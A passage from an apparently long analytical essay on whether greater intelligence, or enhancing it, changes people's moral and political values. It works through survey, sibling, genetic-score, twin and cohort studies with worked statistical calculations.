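Researchers usually centre Schwartz scores, by subtracting each person's average rating, but not moral foundation scores. Centring can turn a fall in a score into a rise. If each British score fell by the figure for its group in the second study, care and equality would fall by 0.18 for each additional standard deviation of ability, and the other four concerns by 0.25. The average fall would be (2 × 0.18 + 4 × 0.25) / 6 ≈ 0.23, so after centring, care and equality would rise by about 0.05.

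So the British results could look fairly similar to the Australian ones if researchers scored them the same way. More intelligent people would appear to care slightly more about others' welfare and less about authority, and the links would be weak. This is only a rough calculation, because it treats the model's figures as if they applied directly to each score.

A Polish study allows a more direct check. In *Kompetencje społeczne i wartości* ("Social skills and values"), Rybałtowska and Zalewska (2022) compared 56 members of Mensa, a society for people who score at least two standard deviations above average on an intelligence test, with 57 people who had never belonged to it. They used Schwartz's questionnaire without centring the scores. Across all the values, members' ratings averaged 4.10 on the six-point scale and non-members' averaged 4.34. Subtracting each group's average from its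 score for each value shows what centring would have done.

| Group of values | Mensa members | Others | Difference | Difference after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 4.39 | 4.82 | −0.43 | −0.19 |
| Conservation | 3.74 | 4.16 | −0.42 | −0.18 |
| Self-enhancement | 3.77 | 3.88 | −0.11 | +0.13 |
| Openness to change | 4.80 | 4.67 | +0.13 | +0.37 |

Centring more than halves the gap in self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism) without reversing it, but it does reverse the gap in self-enhancement. On these figures, differences in scoring can explain some of the disagreement between Australia and Britain, but probably not all of it.

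The Polish groups also differed in sex ratio, with women making up 82% of the comparison group but only 45% of the Mensa members. Some research finds that women value other people's welfare more than men do. For sex to explain the whole uncentred gap in self-transcendence, which is about 0.6 standard deviations, women would have to score about 1.6 standard deviations higher than men, and that is hardly believable. To explain the whole centred gap, they would have to score about 0.7 standard deviations higher. That is still a large difference, but sex could well explain part of the centred gap.

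Whether to centre ratings on each person's average depends on what that average means. Schneider, Hernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Can you tell people's cognitive ability level from their response patterns in questionnaires?*, cite research in which people with lower ability agreed more readily with statements of any kind. *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests* adds that they seem to choose the ends of a scale more often. Since most people think that kindness and fairness matter, someone who favours the ends of the scale will mostly choose the top end when rating these values.

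Such answering habits could explain much of the British result. If ability correlated at −0.2 with readiness to agree, and readiness to agree correlated at 0.5 with each moral score, ability would correlate with each score at about −0.2 × 0.5 = −0.10, even if clever people cared as much about morality as everyone else. Schneider and colleagues describe the known links between ability and answering habits as modest, so the habits may not explain the whole result.

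The Polish study also provides some evidence that self-ratings can mislead. Some participants asked a friend to rate their social skills. On a four-point scale, the Mensa members rated their own ability to cooperate 0.39 points lower than their friends did, while the other participants rated theirs 0.29 points lower. On skills such as getting people to work for a common cause, the gap was 0.42 points for members and 0.17 for the others. The friends' ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. Someone who underrates their own helpfulness may also underrate how much they resemble the helpful people in Schwartz's portraits.

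But a low average could also reflect a real difference in values. The moral foundations questionnaire covers only moral concerns, so someone who cared less about morality in general and more about money would score low on all six foundations, and centring would hide this. Schwartz's questionnaire is better suited to this case because it includes selfish values. If cleverer people were more selfish, power and achievement should take up a larger share of their ratings. The Polish figures show slight signs of this, but the Australian applicants with higher ability gave relatively more weight to benevolence and universalism.

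The wording of the questions is another possible cause. Many statements in the moral foundations questionnaire are about feelings, such as anger or disgust, while Schwartz's questions are about what is important to people. A doctor might think that everyone's suffering matters equally and still feel little when she reads about a stranger's accident. To find out how much of the conflict is due to scoring and how much to wording, researchers could give both questionnaires to the same people, with some statements reversed so that agreeing with everything would not raise the score.

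### Studies that found almost nothing

In *Character strengths and fluid intelligence*, Kretzschmar, Wagner and colleagues (2022) looked for links between fluid intelligence and 24 good traits, among them kindness, honesty, fairness, bravery and forgiveness. In four samples of between 193 and 330 people, only love of learning had a consistent link with intelligence, and it was small. The early psychologist Edward Thorndike had claimed a broader link, between intelligence and "virtue and goodwill toward men".

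For one sample, the researchers used ratings of 324 adults by people who knew them well, mostly friends, relatives and partners, instead of relying entirely on self-reports. Intelligent people who only thought they were kinder than average would not get higher ratings from others for that reason. However, the samples were too small to rule out weak links. With 193 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be statistically significant, and with 330 about 0.11. The study also has no results for crystallised intelligence, because the vocabulary test given to the adults worked badly and the researchers dropped it. Its results are therefore compatible with Anglim and Marty's, where fluid intelligence also had little relationship with benevolence.

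The exception fits Bostrom's guess that people with a gift are at least as eager as others to develop it, though here too the causation may run the other way.

Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019), in *Bright mind, moral mind?*, studied a narrower kind of moral judgement by asking people whether it would be right to kill or hurt one person to save several others. Approving is a consequentialist answer, based on outcomes, while refusing because nobody may be used in that way is a deontological answer, based on duties and rights. According to a well-known theory, deontological answers come from a fast emotional reaction, and people have to reason their way to consequentialist ones. If so, one might expect more intelligent people to approve more often.

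Across three studies with 675 participants, intelligence was almost unrelated to consequentialist judgement, with an average correlation of −0.02. The results were about seven times more probable if there was no link than if there was the hypothesised positive link, though this ratio ranged from about 3 to 200 under different starting assumptions. The correlation between intelligence and deontological judgement was 0.04.

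In one of the studies, the researchers also tried to separate concern for outcomes from dislike of causing harm. For example, they asked about torturing someone to stop a bomb and about torturing someone to keep them from vandalising a bus stop. A person who objects to both probably has a strong aversion to torture, while a person who objects only to the second is weighing the results. Neither attitude seemed to depend on intelligence, even when the researchers measured the two separately.

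This null result helps separate values from beliefs, which changed together in Ruth's case, making it hard to tell which had altered her choices. A dilemma of this kind tells everyone what each action will lead to, so people who answer differently are presumably giving different weight to the same considerations. Intelligence may have no effect here because it is useful largely for prediction, and the dilemma already supplies the predictions. In real life, a more intelligent person might reach a different conclusion because they foresaw that the torture would not work.

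The three correlations varied more than chance would easily explain, although three studies are too few to say why. Two of the studies used Belgian undergraduates, who probably vary less in ability than the general population, which tends to shrink correlations.

Bostyn and colleagues suggest that willingness to think may matter more than ability. Some earlier studies tested whether people check their first thought by giving them short riddles with a tempting wrong answer. Correlations between success on the riddles and consequentialist judgement have ranged from 0.00 to 0.39, and the highest came from a sample of only 41 people. The evidence is mixed, but the distinction matters for enhancement. A woman with an IQ of 130 who never questions her first reaction might keep more of her old moral opinions than a woman with an IQ of 100 who often does.

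### Politics, religion and crime

Many more studies have examined politics and religion. *Do Smarter People Have More Conservative Economic Attitudes?* (Jedinger and Burger, 2021) cites a meta-analysis (a study that combines earlier results) of 67 studies on ability and social conservatism. The average correlation was −0.20, and 57 of the studies found that people with higher ability were less conservative. People with higher ability are slightly more conservative on economic issues, such as free markets and low taxes. Jedinger and Burger's own meta-analysis of 46,426 people found an average correlation of 0.07, though results varied widely between studies. For religion, *Meta-analyzing intelligence and religiosity associations* (Dürlinger and Pietschnig, 2022) combined 89 studies of 201,457 people and found a small but robust negative link with intelligence. The link is clearer for belief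 than for behaviour, perhaps because people also go to services to please their families or see their friends. *The negative intelligence-religiosity link may be differentiated according to cognitive test g-loadings* (Dürlinger and Pietschnig, 2026) cites correlations between intelligence and belief ranging from −0.12 to −0.26. In the large American sample it analysed, correlations between ten ability tests and attendance at services ranged from −0.15 to 0.04.

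The American figures show how easily a correlation can mislead. The test most strongly related to not attending religious services covered cars and workshop tools, but learning about these is unlikely to make people lose interest in church. Men did much better on this test than women and also attended less often. Sex had a correlation of about 0.45 with the test and about 0.11 with attendance, so sex alone would produce a correlation of roughly 0.45 × 0.11 ≈ 0.05 between the two, a third of the observed correlation.

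Jedinger and Burger considered three explanations for the economic results, and each gives a different answer to whether enhancement would change a person's values:

- **Self-interest.** Able people earn more, and people with more money have more to lose from taxes. They may want what everyone else wants and simply have a different bank balance.
- **Economic knowledge.** Able people may find it easier to understand arguments for trade and competition. In that case they have different beliefs about how to make a country prosper, but the same goal.
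- **A need for certainty.** People with lower ability may find change and ambiguity more stressful, and so prefer policies that keep things as they are. This comes closer to a difference in values, because security is one of the ten on Schwartz's list.

In an American survey of 3,375 people, Jedinger and Burger found evidence of two opposing links between cognitive ability and economic views. People with higher ability tended to have higher incomes, which were associated with more conservative economic views. They also tended to have less need for certainty, which was associated with less conservative economic views. The two influences partly cancel out, but enhancement might strengthen one without the other.

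People with lower cognitive ability commit more crime on average. *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* reports that the link appears in self-reported offending as well as in official records, so it isn't only due to smarter offenders avoiding being caught. *The Role of Dynamic Risk and Protective Factors in Predicting Violent Recidivism* puts the IQ gap between delinquents and others at about half a standard deviation.

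### How far would thirty points move someone?

Suppose that a correlation r between ability and some value were entirely causal. If a person's ability rose by k standard deviations, the value would then shift by

shift = r × k

standard deviations. A gain of 30 IQ points means that k = 2. With r = 0.1, the shift is 0.2.

With a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, a person picked at random from an enhanced population would score higher than one picked at random from an ordinary population about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if enhancement made no difference. This chance is Φ(0.2 / √2), where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a point. We divide by √2 because differences between two randomly chosen people have a spread √2 times as large as the spread among individuals.

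The table shows the same calculation with the published figures. The last column gives the chance that the enhanced person would be further in the direction of the shift.

| What the surveys measured | r | Shift after 30 points | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social conservatism | −0.20 | −0.40 | 61% |
| Economic conservatism | 0.07 | 0.14 | 54% |
| Religious belief, weaker estimate | −0.12 | −0.24 | 57% |
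| Religious belief, stronger estimate | −0.26 | −0.52 | 64% |
| Care and equality, second British study | −0.18 | −0.36 | 60% |
| Loyalty, authority, purity and proportionality, second British study | −0.25 | −0.50 | 64% |
| Approval of sacrificing one to save several | −0.02 | −0.04 | 51% |

If Ruth had been exactly average in social conservatism, she would end up around the 34th percentile of the group she started in. Her friends might notice, but they would hardly think she had become a different person.

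A society could change noticeably even if most of its members changed little, because small shifts can have larger effects at the extremes. If social conservatism follows a bell curve, about 2.3% of people are more than two standard deviations above the average. If everyone became less conservative by 0.4 standard deviations, only about 0.8% would still be above that point, a fall of nearly two thirds.

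These estimates assume that the correlations are causal, but some are surely only partly causal or not causal at all. Clever children tend to have educated parents, who pass on opinions as well as abilities. If half of the correlation with social conservatism came from family background, Ruth's shift would be −0.20 instead of −0.40. Comparing siblings removes part of this problem.

Ordinary surveys also compare people with higher and lower ability in the same society, whereas enhancement might raise everyone's ability. A man who becomes cleverer than his colleagues may get a better job and start to resent high taxes. If his colleagues all improve equally, he gains no advantage over them and has no self-interested reason to change his mind about how much the rich should pay. But if economic knowledge explains the link instead, the whole population might change its mind.

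The effect of intelligence may also depend on where people live. The University of Bath's *Childhood disadvantage can limit the social benefits of intelligence later in life* reports that people with higher ability are more trusting, but the link is much weaker in poorer countries. Clever children may learn to trust people if they grow up somewhere safe, and to be careful if they grow up somewhere violent. Trust is more a belief than a value, but beliefs about other people probably influence how much someone comes to care about security or loyalty. Figures from Britain and Australia may therefore not hold everywhere.

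Even within one country, a correlation fits a single straight line to a relationship that may be curved. Suppose social conservatism falls by 0.4 standard deviations for every 15 IQ points up to 100 and then stays level. The correlation across the whole population would still be about −0.20, because half the people are below 100. But Ruth starts at 100, so gaining 30 points would not change her social conservatism.

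Surveys include too few people with very high IQs to show whether the relationship between intelligence and values keeps the same shape at the top of the range. If the Australian applicants had the same spread of ability as the general population, about 350 of them had an IQ above 130, about 20 were above 145, and there was only about a 40% chance that anyone was above 160. Researchers can therefore say something about a rise in IQ from 100 to 130, but almost nothing about a rise from 130 to 160.

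### Do values narrow at the top?

If reasoning leads people towards the same values, as Michael Smith thought it would in fully rational people, then highly intelligent people should disagree less than others. A correlation between intelligence and a value does not by itself imply much agreement. If r is 0.2 and the spread is equal at every level of intelligence, the standard deviation of that value among people with the same IQ is √(1 − 0.2²) ≈ 98% of the general population's. If highly intelligent people do agree substantially more than others, the correlation would not show it, but studies of gifted people could.

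The Marburg Giftedness Project in Germany began by testing more than 7,000 eight- and nine-year-olds in the 1987–88 school year. Researchers selected a group with an IQ of at least 130 and another with an IQ near 100, matched for sex and family background, and confirmed their ability with new tests six years later. *High IQ men tend to be less conservative than their average peers* (Petrova, 2026) describes what they found when the participants were about 43. Eighty-seven gifted and 71 non-gifted participants answered a survey about politics.

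The gifted and non-gifted groups both placed themselves near the middle of the left-right political scale. They did not differ significantly in their support for free markets, socialism or individual freedom. They differed only in conservatism, meaning attachment to tradition and a stable social order. Gifted men were less conservative than the other men, but women in the two groups were about equally conservative.

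This comparison is better than most because the researchers chose the participants in childhood. Adults who volunteer through a gifted society may be unusual in ways other than intelligence, and the review *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025) lists participant selection among the problems in research on this subject. Matching for family background also removes some of the influence of educated parents.

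But the samples were small. If the correlation of −0.20 with social conservatism reflects a linear relationship, people two standard deviations apart in ability should differ by about 0.4 standard deviations. A study comparing groups of 87 and 71 people has about a 70% chance of detecting a difference of that size, but only about a 14% chance of detecting the 0.14 predicted for economic attitudes. Finding no difference in economic attitudes is therefore very weak evidence that none exists. The result for men is also less secure than if it had appeared in both sexes, because splitting the sample leaves fewer people in each group and adds comparisons that could show a difference by chance.

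The researchers took the results to support the idea that intelligent people avoid extreme positions because they see them as too simple, but the averages do not really show this. A group averages 5 on a ten-point scale if everyone chooses 5, and also if half choose 1 and half choose 9. The less gifted adults were also near the middle, so moderation does not seem to be special to the gifted. Testing whether gifted people agree more with one another would require comparing the spread of answers in each group.

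Rybałtowska and Zalewska published the figures needed for this. The table gives the standard deviation of each group's ratings, so a smaller number means people in the group agree more.

| Group of values | Mensa members | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Conservation | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Self-enhancement | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Openness to change | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The members agreed slightly more about openness to change and less about conservation and self-enhancement, but chance could easily produce differences of this size. The members showed no sign of having converged on one set of values, even though one might expect people who join the same society to have more in common than people who merely have the same IQ.

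The more even mix of men and women among the members may have widened their spread a little. The groups are also too small to reliably detect a moderate effect. With 56 or 57 people in each, the members' spread would have to be about a quarter smaller than the others' to rule out chance with much confidence. A larger study could check whether gifted people give more similar answers after they have had time to discuss a question than when they answer straight away.

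## Comparisons of siblings and genetic scores

Comparing siblings removes much of the influence of family background from the link between intelligence and values, because they usually grow up with the same parents, home, church and neighbourhood.

The genetic differences between full siblings are also close to random. Each parent has two copies of nearly every gene and passes one of them to each child at random. If a girl inherited more of the variants that raise ability than her brother did, the reason can't be that her parents were richer or less devout, because she and her brother have the same parents.

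### What the comparison removes

Suppose that a person's score on some value depends on their IQ, on their family and on everything else. For sibling i in family j,

Vᵢⱼ = β × IQᵢⱼ + Fⱼ + eᵢⱼ

V is the score on the value, and β is how far that score moves when IQ rises by one unit. F stands for everything the siblings share, and e for all other influences, including noise in the questionnaire. Subtracting one sibling's equation from the other's gives

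V₁ⱼ − V₂ⱼ = β × (IQ₁ⱼ − IQ₂ⱼ) + (e₁ⱼ − e₂ⱼ)

F has dropped out, so we don't need to measure it. But β is a causal effect only if the remaining influences are unrelated to the gap in IQ. A teacher who took an interest in one sister might have raised her test scores and also taught her to value independence. β would then reflect the teacher's influence on her values as well as any effect of IQ.

Sibling comparisons also magnify the effect of noise in the IQ test. Ahlskog and Oskarsson (2022), in *Quantifying Bias from Measurable and Unmeasurable Confounders Across Three Domains*, give a formula for the simplest case, with IQ as the only predictor:

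observed effect = true effect × (1 − n / (1 − ρ))

Here n is the share of the variation in test scores that is noise, and ρ is the correlation between the scores of the two people in a pair. Suppose n is 0.1 and the true effect is 0.20. The measured effect would be 0.18 for unrelated people (ρ = 0), 0.16 for ordinary siblings if their scores correlate at 0.5, and 0.10 for identical twins if theirs correlate at 0.8. So when a link is weaker within families, noise may explain some of the difference.

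### Siblings and their politics

*Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment* (Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues) studied more than 300 American families with biological or adopted children. The children joined the study at about 15 on average and answered questions about politics at about 32. *Genetic variations help explain the link between cognitive ability and liberalism* (Dolan, 2024) reports that the sample included 82 pairs of biological siblings, 96 pairs of adopted siblings and 35 pairs with one biological and one adopted child.

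The researchers used six scales: political orientation, authoritarianism, egalitarianism, social liberalism, fiscal conservatism and religiousness. IQ predicted all six before they took family into account. The table gives their within-family estimates for the younger generation. Each estimate is the difference, in standard deviations, associated with an IQ one standard deviation higher. The range beside it is the 95% margin of error, calculated from the published standard errors.

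| Scale | Difference within families | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritarianism | −0.33 | −0.48 to −0.19 |
| Social liberalism | +0.23 | +0.11 to +0.34 |
| Left-wing orientation | +0.10 | −0.06 to +0.26 |
| Egalitarianism | +0.10 | −0.06 to +0.25 |
| Fiscal conservatism | −0.11 | −0.28 to +0.05 |
| Religiousness | −0.01 | −0.15 to +0.13 |

Only the links with authoritarianism and social liberalism clearly survived. Both also survived when the researchers took account of education and income.

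Suppose Ruth, the bookkeeper, had a sister whose IQ was 15 points (one standard deviation) higher than hers. The sister should be about a third of a standard deviation less authoritarian. If Ruth were average in authoritarianism, her sister would be around the 37th percentile. If the effect is causal and linear, raising Ruth's own IQ by 30 points would move her to about the 25th percentile.

But few siblings differ by that much. If full siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5, the average gap is about 12 points, and only about one pair in 20 differs by 30 points or more. That would be about four of the 82 biological pairs.

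The sample was too small to show that intelligence has no effect on the other scales. An estimate had to reach about 0.16 to be statistically significant, and the estimates for egalitarianism and fiscal conservatism could easily reflect real effects of about 0.1. But the estimate for religiousness is almost exactly zero. Its margin of error includes the weaker survey estimate of the link with religious belief (−0.12) but not the stronger one (−0.26), so in these families at least, upbringing probably explains a good part of the link.

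Adopted siblings share a home, but their genes are not random draws from the same parents. The effect of IQ did not differ significantly between participants with a biological sibling in the study and those without one, but the study could have missed quite a large difference.

The researchers were surprised that, across the whole sample, more intelligent people were less conservative about economics, since earlier studies had usually found them slightly more so. Edwards told Dolan that the relationship may have changed over time, as the participants gave their views in around 2017, and that the effect of intelligence on beliefs probably depends on culture. For example, intelligent people may tend to meet other intelligent people and pick up whatever opinions are common among them. Their friends' influence would then be part of the total effect of intelligence but not of the direct effect.

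Authoritarianism and social liberalism are also political attitudes, not values in Schwartz's sense. A woman might become less authoritarian because she now thinks harsh punishments don't work. Still, a lower regard for obedience is close to the lower regard for conformity that the Australian survey found among more able job applicants.

### Using genes in place of test scores

A polygenic score adds up many genetic variants, each with a weight that reflects how strongly it goes with a trait in a large sample:

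score = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + …

Each x is the number of copies of a variant that a person carries (0, 1 or 2), and each b is that variant's weight, which is usually tiny. Lin and Plomin (2025), in *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'*, found that their score predicted almost none of the variation in ability in infancy but 12% of it by early adulthood. That is a correlation of about 0.35, so the score is still a poor guide to any one person's intelligence.

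The advantage of a polygenic score is that it is fixed at conception. An inspiring teacher may raise a girl's IQ, but neither the teacher nor the girl's political views can change her genes.

Edwards and colleagues compared people whose parents had the same average score, which isolates chance differences in the genes people inherit in much the same way as comparing siblings does. A score one standard deviation higher went with an IQ 0.30 standard deviations higher (about 4.6 points) and views 0.18 standard deviations more liberal on a composite of the political scales. Of the separate scales, the score predicted social liberalism and lower authoritarianism within families, the same two that IQ predicted. When the researchers controlled for education and income, the figure for the composite fell to 0.11 and was no longer statistically significant.

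If the genes affect politics only by raising IQ, the effect of IQ is the second number divided by the first:

0.18 / 0.30 ≈ 0.6

This estimate of 0.6 is nearly three times the 0.22 the researchers found for the composite when they used IQ itself. The gap may be due to chance, because the margin of error on the 0.6 runs from about 0 to 1.2. It may also mean that the genes affect politics in some way other than through IQ.

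### Other routes from genes to values

A variant that raises IQ may also affect other traits, for instance by making a child more curious about strangers or less anxious about disorder. Either could change what the child comes to value even if their intelligence stayed the same. Some variants in the score may not affect intelligence at all, and may only have been correlated with it in the samples researchers used to choose the weights.

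Let γ be the effect of the score on IQ, β the effect of IQ on politics, and α the effect of the score on politics by all other routes. Comparing people within families by their scores then measures

γβ + α

With γ at 0.30, very different combinations produce the observed 0.18:

| Effect of IQ (β) | Other routes (α) | What the study would observe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
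| 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

In the last row, intelligence has no effect on politics. Comparing siblings by IQ makes that less likely, but it has a similar problem, since whatever made one sibling cleverer may also have affected their politics directly. Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that using genes removes confounding by the environment but may add to confounding by other genetic routes.

How much these other routes matter depends on the kind of enhancement. Even if a gene that improves memory also makes people more curious about strangers, a drug that improves memory need not. But parents who choose between embryos by polygenic score are choosing between possible siblings, and they would get all the effects of the genes they select, so γβ + α is the right quantity for them. On the American figures, an embryo with a score one standard deviation higher would, on average, grow up to be about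 0.18 standard deviations more liberal, assuming a similar society. This difference would not show that the extra intelligence had changed the child's values.

### How much of the prediction survives?

A polygenic score can predict ability in the population partly because clever parents give their children both genes and books. Only the predictive power that remains when siblings are compared can come from the child's own genes, and estimates of how much remains differ.

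King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* describes a British study that followed twins from age 7 to 26 and separated prediction within families from prediction between them. About half of the scores' predictive power remained within families. A 2026 estimate from 4,642 pairs of British siblings is much higher, at about 88%. The researchers who made this estimate work for a company with a commercial interest in genetic prediction and did not publish full details of how they built their score, though they say a score built from public results led to the same conclusions.

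The margin of error on the 88% runs from about 78% to 97%, so chance in that sample doesn't explain the disagreement. The two studies used different scores and tests. A score built to predict years of schooling should lose more of its predictive power within families than one built to predict ability, because parents with more schooling also tend to provide a more bookish home. Age and place may also matter. Starr, Ruks and colleagues found in *Within- and between-family genetic effects on educational achievement vary across countries* that genetic effects on school results within families varied by country and age.

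In research on values, the other routes would cause more error if less of a score's correlation with ability survived within families. Suppose that correlation is 0.35 in the population. Within families, γ would be about 0.31 if 88% of it survives and 0.175 if half does. Dividing by γ, as in the calculation above, turns a small direct effect of 0.03 into an error of 0.10 in the first case and 0.17 in the second.

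Studies that use genetic scores without comparing relatives can be harder to interpret. *Genes, Cognitive Skills, and Preferences* (Graeber, Maneein and Schröder, 2026) linked genetic data from a representative German survey to people's answers about trust, altruism and revenge. People with higher genetic scores for cognitive ability were slightly more trusting (0.09 standard deviations for each standard deviation of the score) and slightly less inclined to retaliate against unfair treatment (0.06). Altruism and helping had no robust link with the score. The analysis took account of parents' education and occupation, but families with similarly educated parents can still differ in how they teach children to treat strangers.

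### Identical twins

Identical twins have essentially the same genes, so a gene that affects both intelligence and politics cannot explain why one twin is more intelligent and more liberal than the other. The difference must come from things that happened to only one of them, such as an illness or a better school, or from noise in the test.

Ahlskog and Oskarsson studied Swedish twins born between 1943 and 1958, who rated 34 policy proposals, such as cutting taxes, leaving the European Union and banning private cars from inner cities. They first estimated the link between IQ and each opinion, controlling for education, income, occupation, parents' background and place of residence, and then compared twins within pairs. Averaged over all 34 proposals, 84% of the link with IQ remained in the within-pair comparison, and the fall was not statistically significant. For the proposals that had a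 significant link in the first estimate, 52% remained.

The second figure is probably too pessimistic. Choosing the links that looked strongest favours those exaggerated by chance, which would tend to shrink in any new comparison. Noise in the IQ test shrinks them further. Twins who stay in touch may also influence each other's opinions, and the researchers found signs that this had exaggerated the fall for IQ.

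The study is the best evidence here that the link between intelligence and political opinion is not just a by-product of shared genes. It is weaker evidence on whether intelligence moves people left or right, because the researchers reversed the scoring of some proposals so that every link started out positive. The average therefore measures the strength of the link between IQ and opinions, but not its direction.

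### Giving, voting and cars in Sweden

People can misreport their own values, so Elinder and Erixson (2025) studied behavior in *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*. They linked ability tests from military enlistment to Swedish public records for 1.2 million people, nearly all of them men born between 1951 and 1979. The men took the tests at 18 or 19, and most of the records date from decades later.

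Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025) reports that men who scored one standard deviation higher were 40% more likely to donate to charity, 31% more likely to vote and 14% more likely to own an environmentally friendly car. These are relative increases. In a draft of the same paper, Elinder and Erixson (2023) put the rise in donating at 7.1 percentage points, from about 17 men in 100 to about 24.

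The researchers also compared nearly 6,000 pairs of male twins. The records did not show which pairs were identical, so the comparison controls for the shared home but for only some of the genetic differences. The table uses the draft's figures, which differ slightly from the published ones.

| Behaviour | All men | Between twin brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Donating to charity | +41% | +26% |
| Voting | +30% | +11% |
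| Having an environmentally friendly car | +14% | +13% |

The car result is uncertain. It was barely significant in the draft, and *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving* (Petrova, 2026) reports that it was not significant between twins in the published version. The study also counted a car owned by anyone in the man's household, so his wife might have chosen it.

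Donating and voting are more convincing, but they may not reveal values. As in the formula for Ruth's choices, an action depends on what a person expects to happen as well as on what they care about. Two brothers may care equally about hungry children, but only one believes that the charity's money reaches the children. Two others may care equally about politics, but one forgets about the election. The voting records came from the 2009 European Parliament election, in which fewer than half of Swedes voted. People had to know what the parliament did to see much point in voting.

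Money seems to matter less than one might expect. In the draft, the estimates hardly changed when the researchers compared twins with the same income, education and family situation. Petrova reports that in the final version education explained part of the link and income did not. A gift of about 20 dollars counted as a donation, and most Swedish men could presumably afford that. Charities reported gifts directly to the tax authorities, so the result is not due to clever men being better at filling in forms.

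That leaves foresight, knowledge and organisation. Experiments in which people divide money with a stranger remove much of the need for these, because everyone has the same sum and knows where it will go. If intelligence made people more generous, more intelligent participants should give more. Elinder and Erixson note that some of these experiments have found that they give more, some that they give less, and some no difference.

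*Learning to give* (2026), a study of siblings in Wisconsin, reports that people with a higher polygenic score for education were more likely to donate money, give blood and volunteer, but finds no clear link between the score and informal help. The score explained only about 2% of the variation in the organised kinds of help, and much less once the researchers accounted for how much schooling people had. Helping a neighbour move a sofa mostly requires being willing, while giving blood also requires finding a clinic and keeping an appointment. If cleverer people simply cared more about others, they should give more informal help too.

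The Swedish researchers found some direct evidence about motives. Among 581 of the men who answered a survey, those who scored one standard deviation higher on the ability test rated themselves 0.15 standard deviations more altruistic. But this was an ordinary correlation, not a comparison of twins, and the survey's rules prevented the researchers from checking whether the men who called themselves altruistic gave more. The German study found no robust link with altruism. On present evidence, intelligence probably makes people somewhat more likely to take part in organised good works, but it is much less clear that it makes them care more about other people.

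### Being born more able

If the assumptions hold, comparing siblings identifies the total effect of having been more able all one's life. The cleverer of two sisters may have read earlier, pleased her teachers, made bookish friends and moved to a city to study. When a researcher asks about her values at 32, her answers may reflect those experiences as well as her ability.

Controlling for schooling and income does not isolate the direct effect of intelligence. Two brothers with the same degree and salary may still have read different books and married into different families. Elinder and Erixson describe the link that remains between intelligence and good works among such brothers as direct, but it includes the effects of every consequence of intelligence that they did not measure.

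If Ruth's IQ rose from 100 to 130 at 45, she would have had none of this history. She would still have her old friends, her church and the vocabulary of someone who left school early, and she would have spent decades building her life around her present values. Her values might therefore change less than a comparison of sisters predicts, at least in the first few years. But they might also change more, because a girl who has always been quick has the chance to question her beliefs as she grows up, whereas Ruth would be examining 45 years of beliefs all at once with her new ability. We can't tell from sibling studies which is more likely, because nobody's ability suddenly rose in any of them.

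## Following people from childhood through education

Comparing siblings can show that the abler one tends to end up less authoritarian, but not when the difference begins. Researchers can find that out by testing children's ability and then asking the same people about their values as adults. If greater ability changes values by itself, bright children should come to hold different values from others, whatever they go on to study.

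### Two British cohorts

The 1970 British Cohort Study follows people born in Britain in one week of April 1970. They took four ability tests at age 10, and at 30 they gave their opinions on crime, obedience, working mothers and race. In *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults* (2008), Ian Deary, David Batty and Catharine Gale reported that the brighter children had become more liberal and less traditional adults. Educational qualifications explained part of the link, and occupation explained none.

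Much of the link remains among people with similar schooling. Hodson and Busseri (2012), in *Bright Minds and Dark Attitudes*, reanalysed data on 7,070 members of the cohort, holding constant their education, their social class and their parents' social class. Boys who scored one standard deviation higher at 10 were 0.40 standard deviations less socially conservative at 30, and for girls the difference was 0.33. The statistical model corrects both figures for measurement error in the tests and questionnaires.

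Taken at face value, this is a large direct effect. An extra 30 points would move Ruth, the bookkeeper, from average to about the 25th percentile for social conservatism, even if she never took another course. But the study controlled for education only crudely, by sorting people into six levels of qualification, so a physics degree counted the same as a law degree. It also didn't account for the parents' opinions, which may have influenced both the children's test scores and their later views.

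The figures are much smaller in an older British cohort, born in one week of March 1958. Hodson and Busseri estimated the link between ability at 11 and social conservatism at 33 at −0.15 for men and −0.18 for women, again with education and class held constant. Schoon et al. (2010), in *Social status, cognitive ability, and educational attainment*, found that qualifications explained part of the link in this cohort and jobs much less. The two cohorts took different tests and answered somewhat different questions, which may be why the figures differ. If the difference is real, twelve years of social change in Britain roughly doubled the association between a child's ability and their later opinions, which would be odd if ability acted on values directly.

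### The Minnesota study

The British researchers compared childhood ability with opinions at a single adult age. Isen, Ludeke and colleagues (2024), in *Is Progressive Ideology on the Test?*, questioned 2,769 young people in Minnesota at 17, before most of them had started college, and again at 24 and 29. The questions were about obscenity, religious authority and strict parenting. Higher scores meant more traditional attitudes.

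Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college*, reports that the Minnesota researchers found no association between intelligence and progressive views at 17. The teenagers who later went to a four-year university were even slightly more traditional than the rest, perhaps because teenagers who do what parents and teachers expect find it easier to get in. One might have expected an association, because *The Development of Gender Role Attitudes During Adolescence* suggests that abler teenagers can more easily reconcile ideas that seem to compete, such as being a good mother and having a career, and so question traditional roles earlier.

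During their twenties, people who never went to college became slightly more traditional, and their childhood intelligence had no measurable effect on how their attitudes changed. Those who went to college became less traditional, and the more intelligent students accounted for most of that change. The shift was largest among people who continued to graduate or professional school. The researchers also studied 3,291 of the participants' parents, who had finished their education long before. Among parents who had been to college, the more intelligent were much less traditional, but this link was fairly weak among those who had stopped after high school.

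Isen and colleagues were testing two ideas about education. On the first, education is a mediator: intelligence gets people into college, and college changes everyone who attends by about the same amount. On the other, education is a moderator, meaning that it alters how much intelligence matters. One can write the change in a person's traditionalism as

change = a + b × IQ + c × college + d × (IQ × college)

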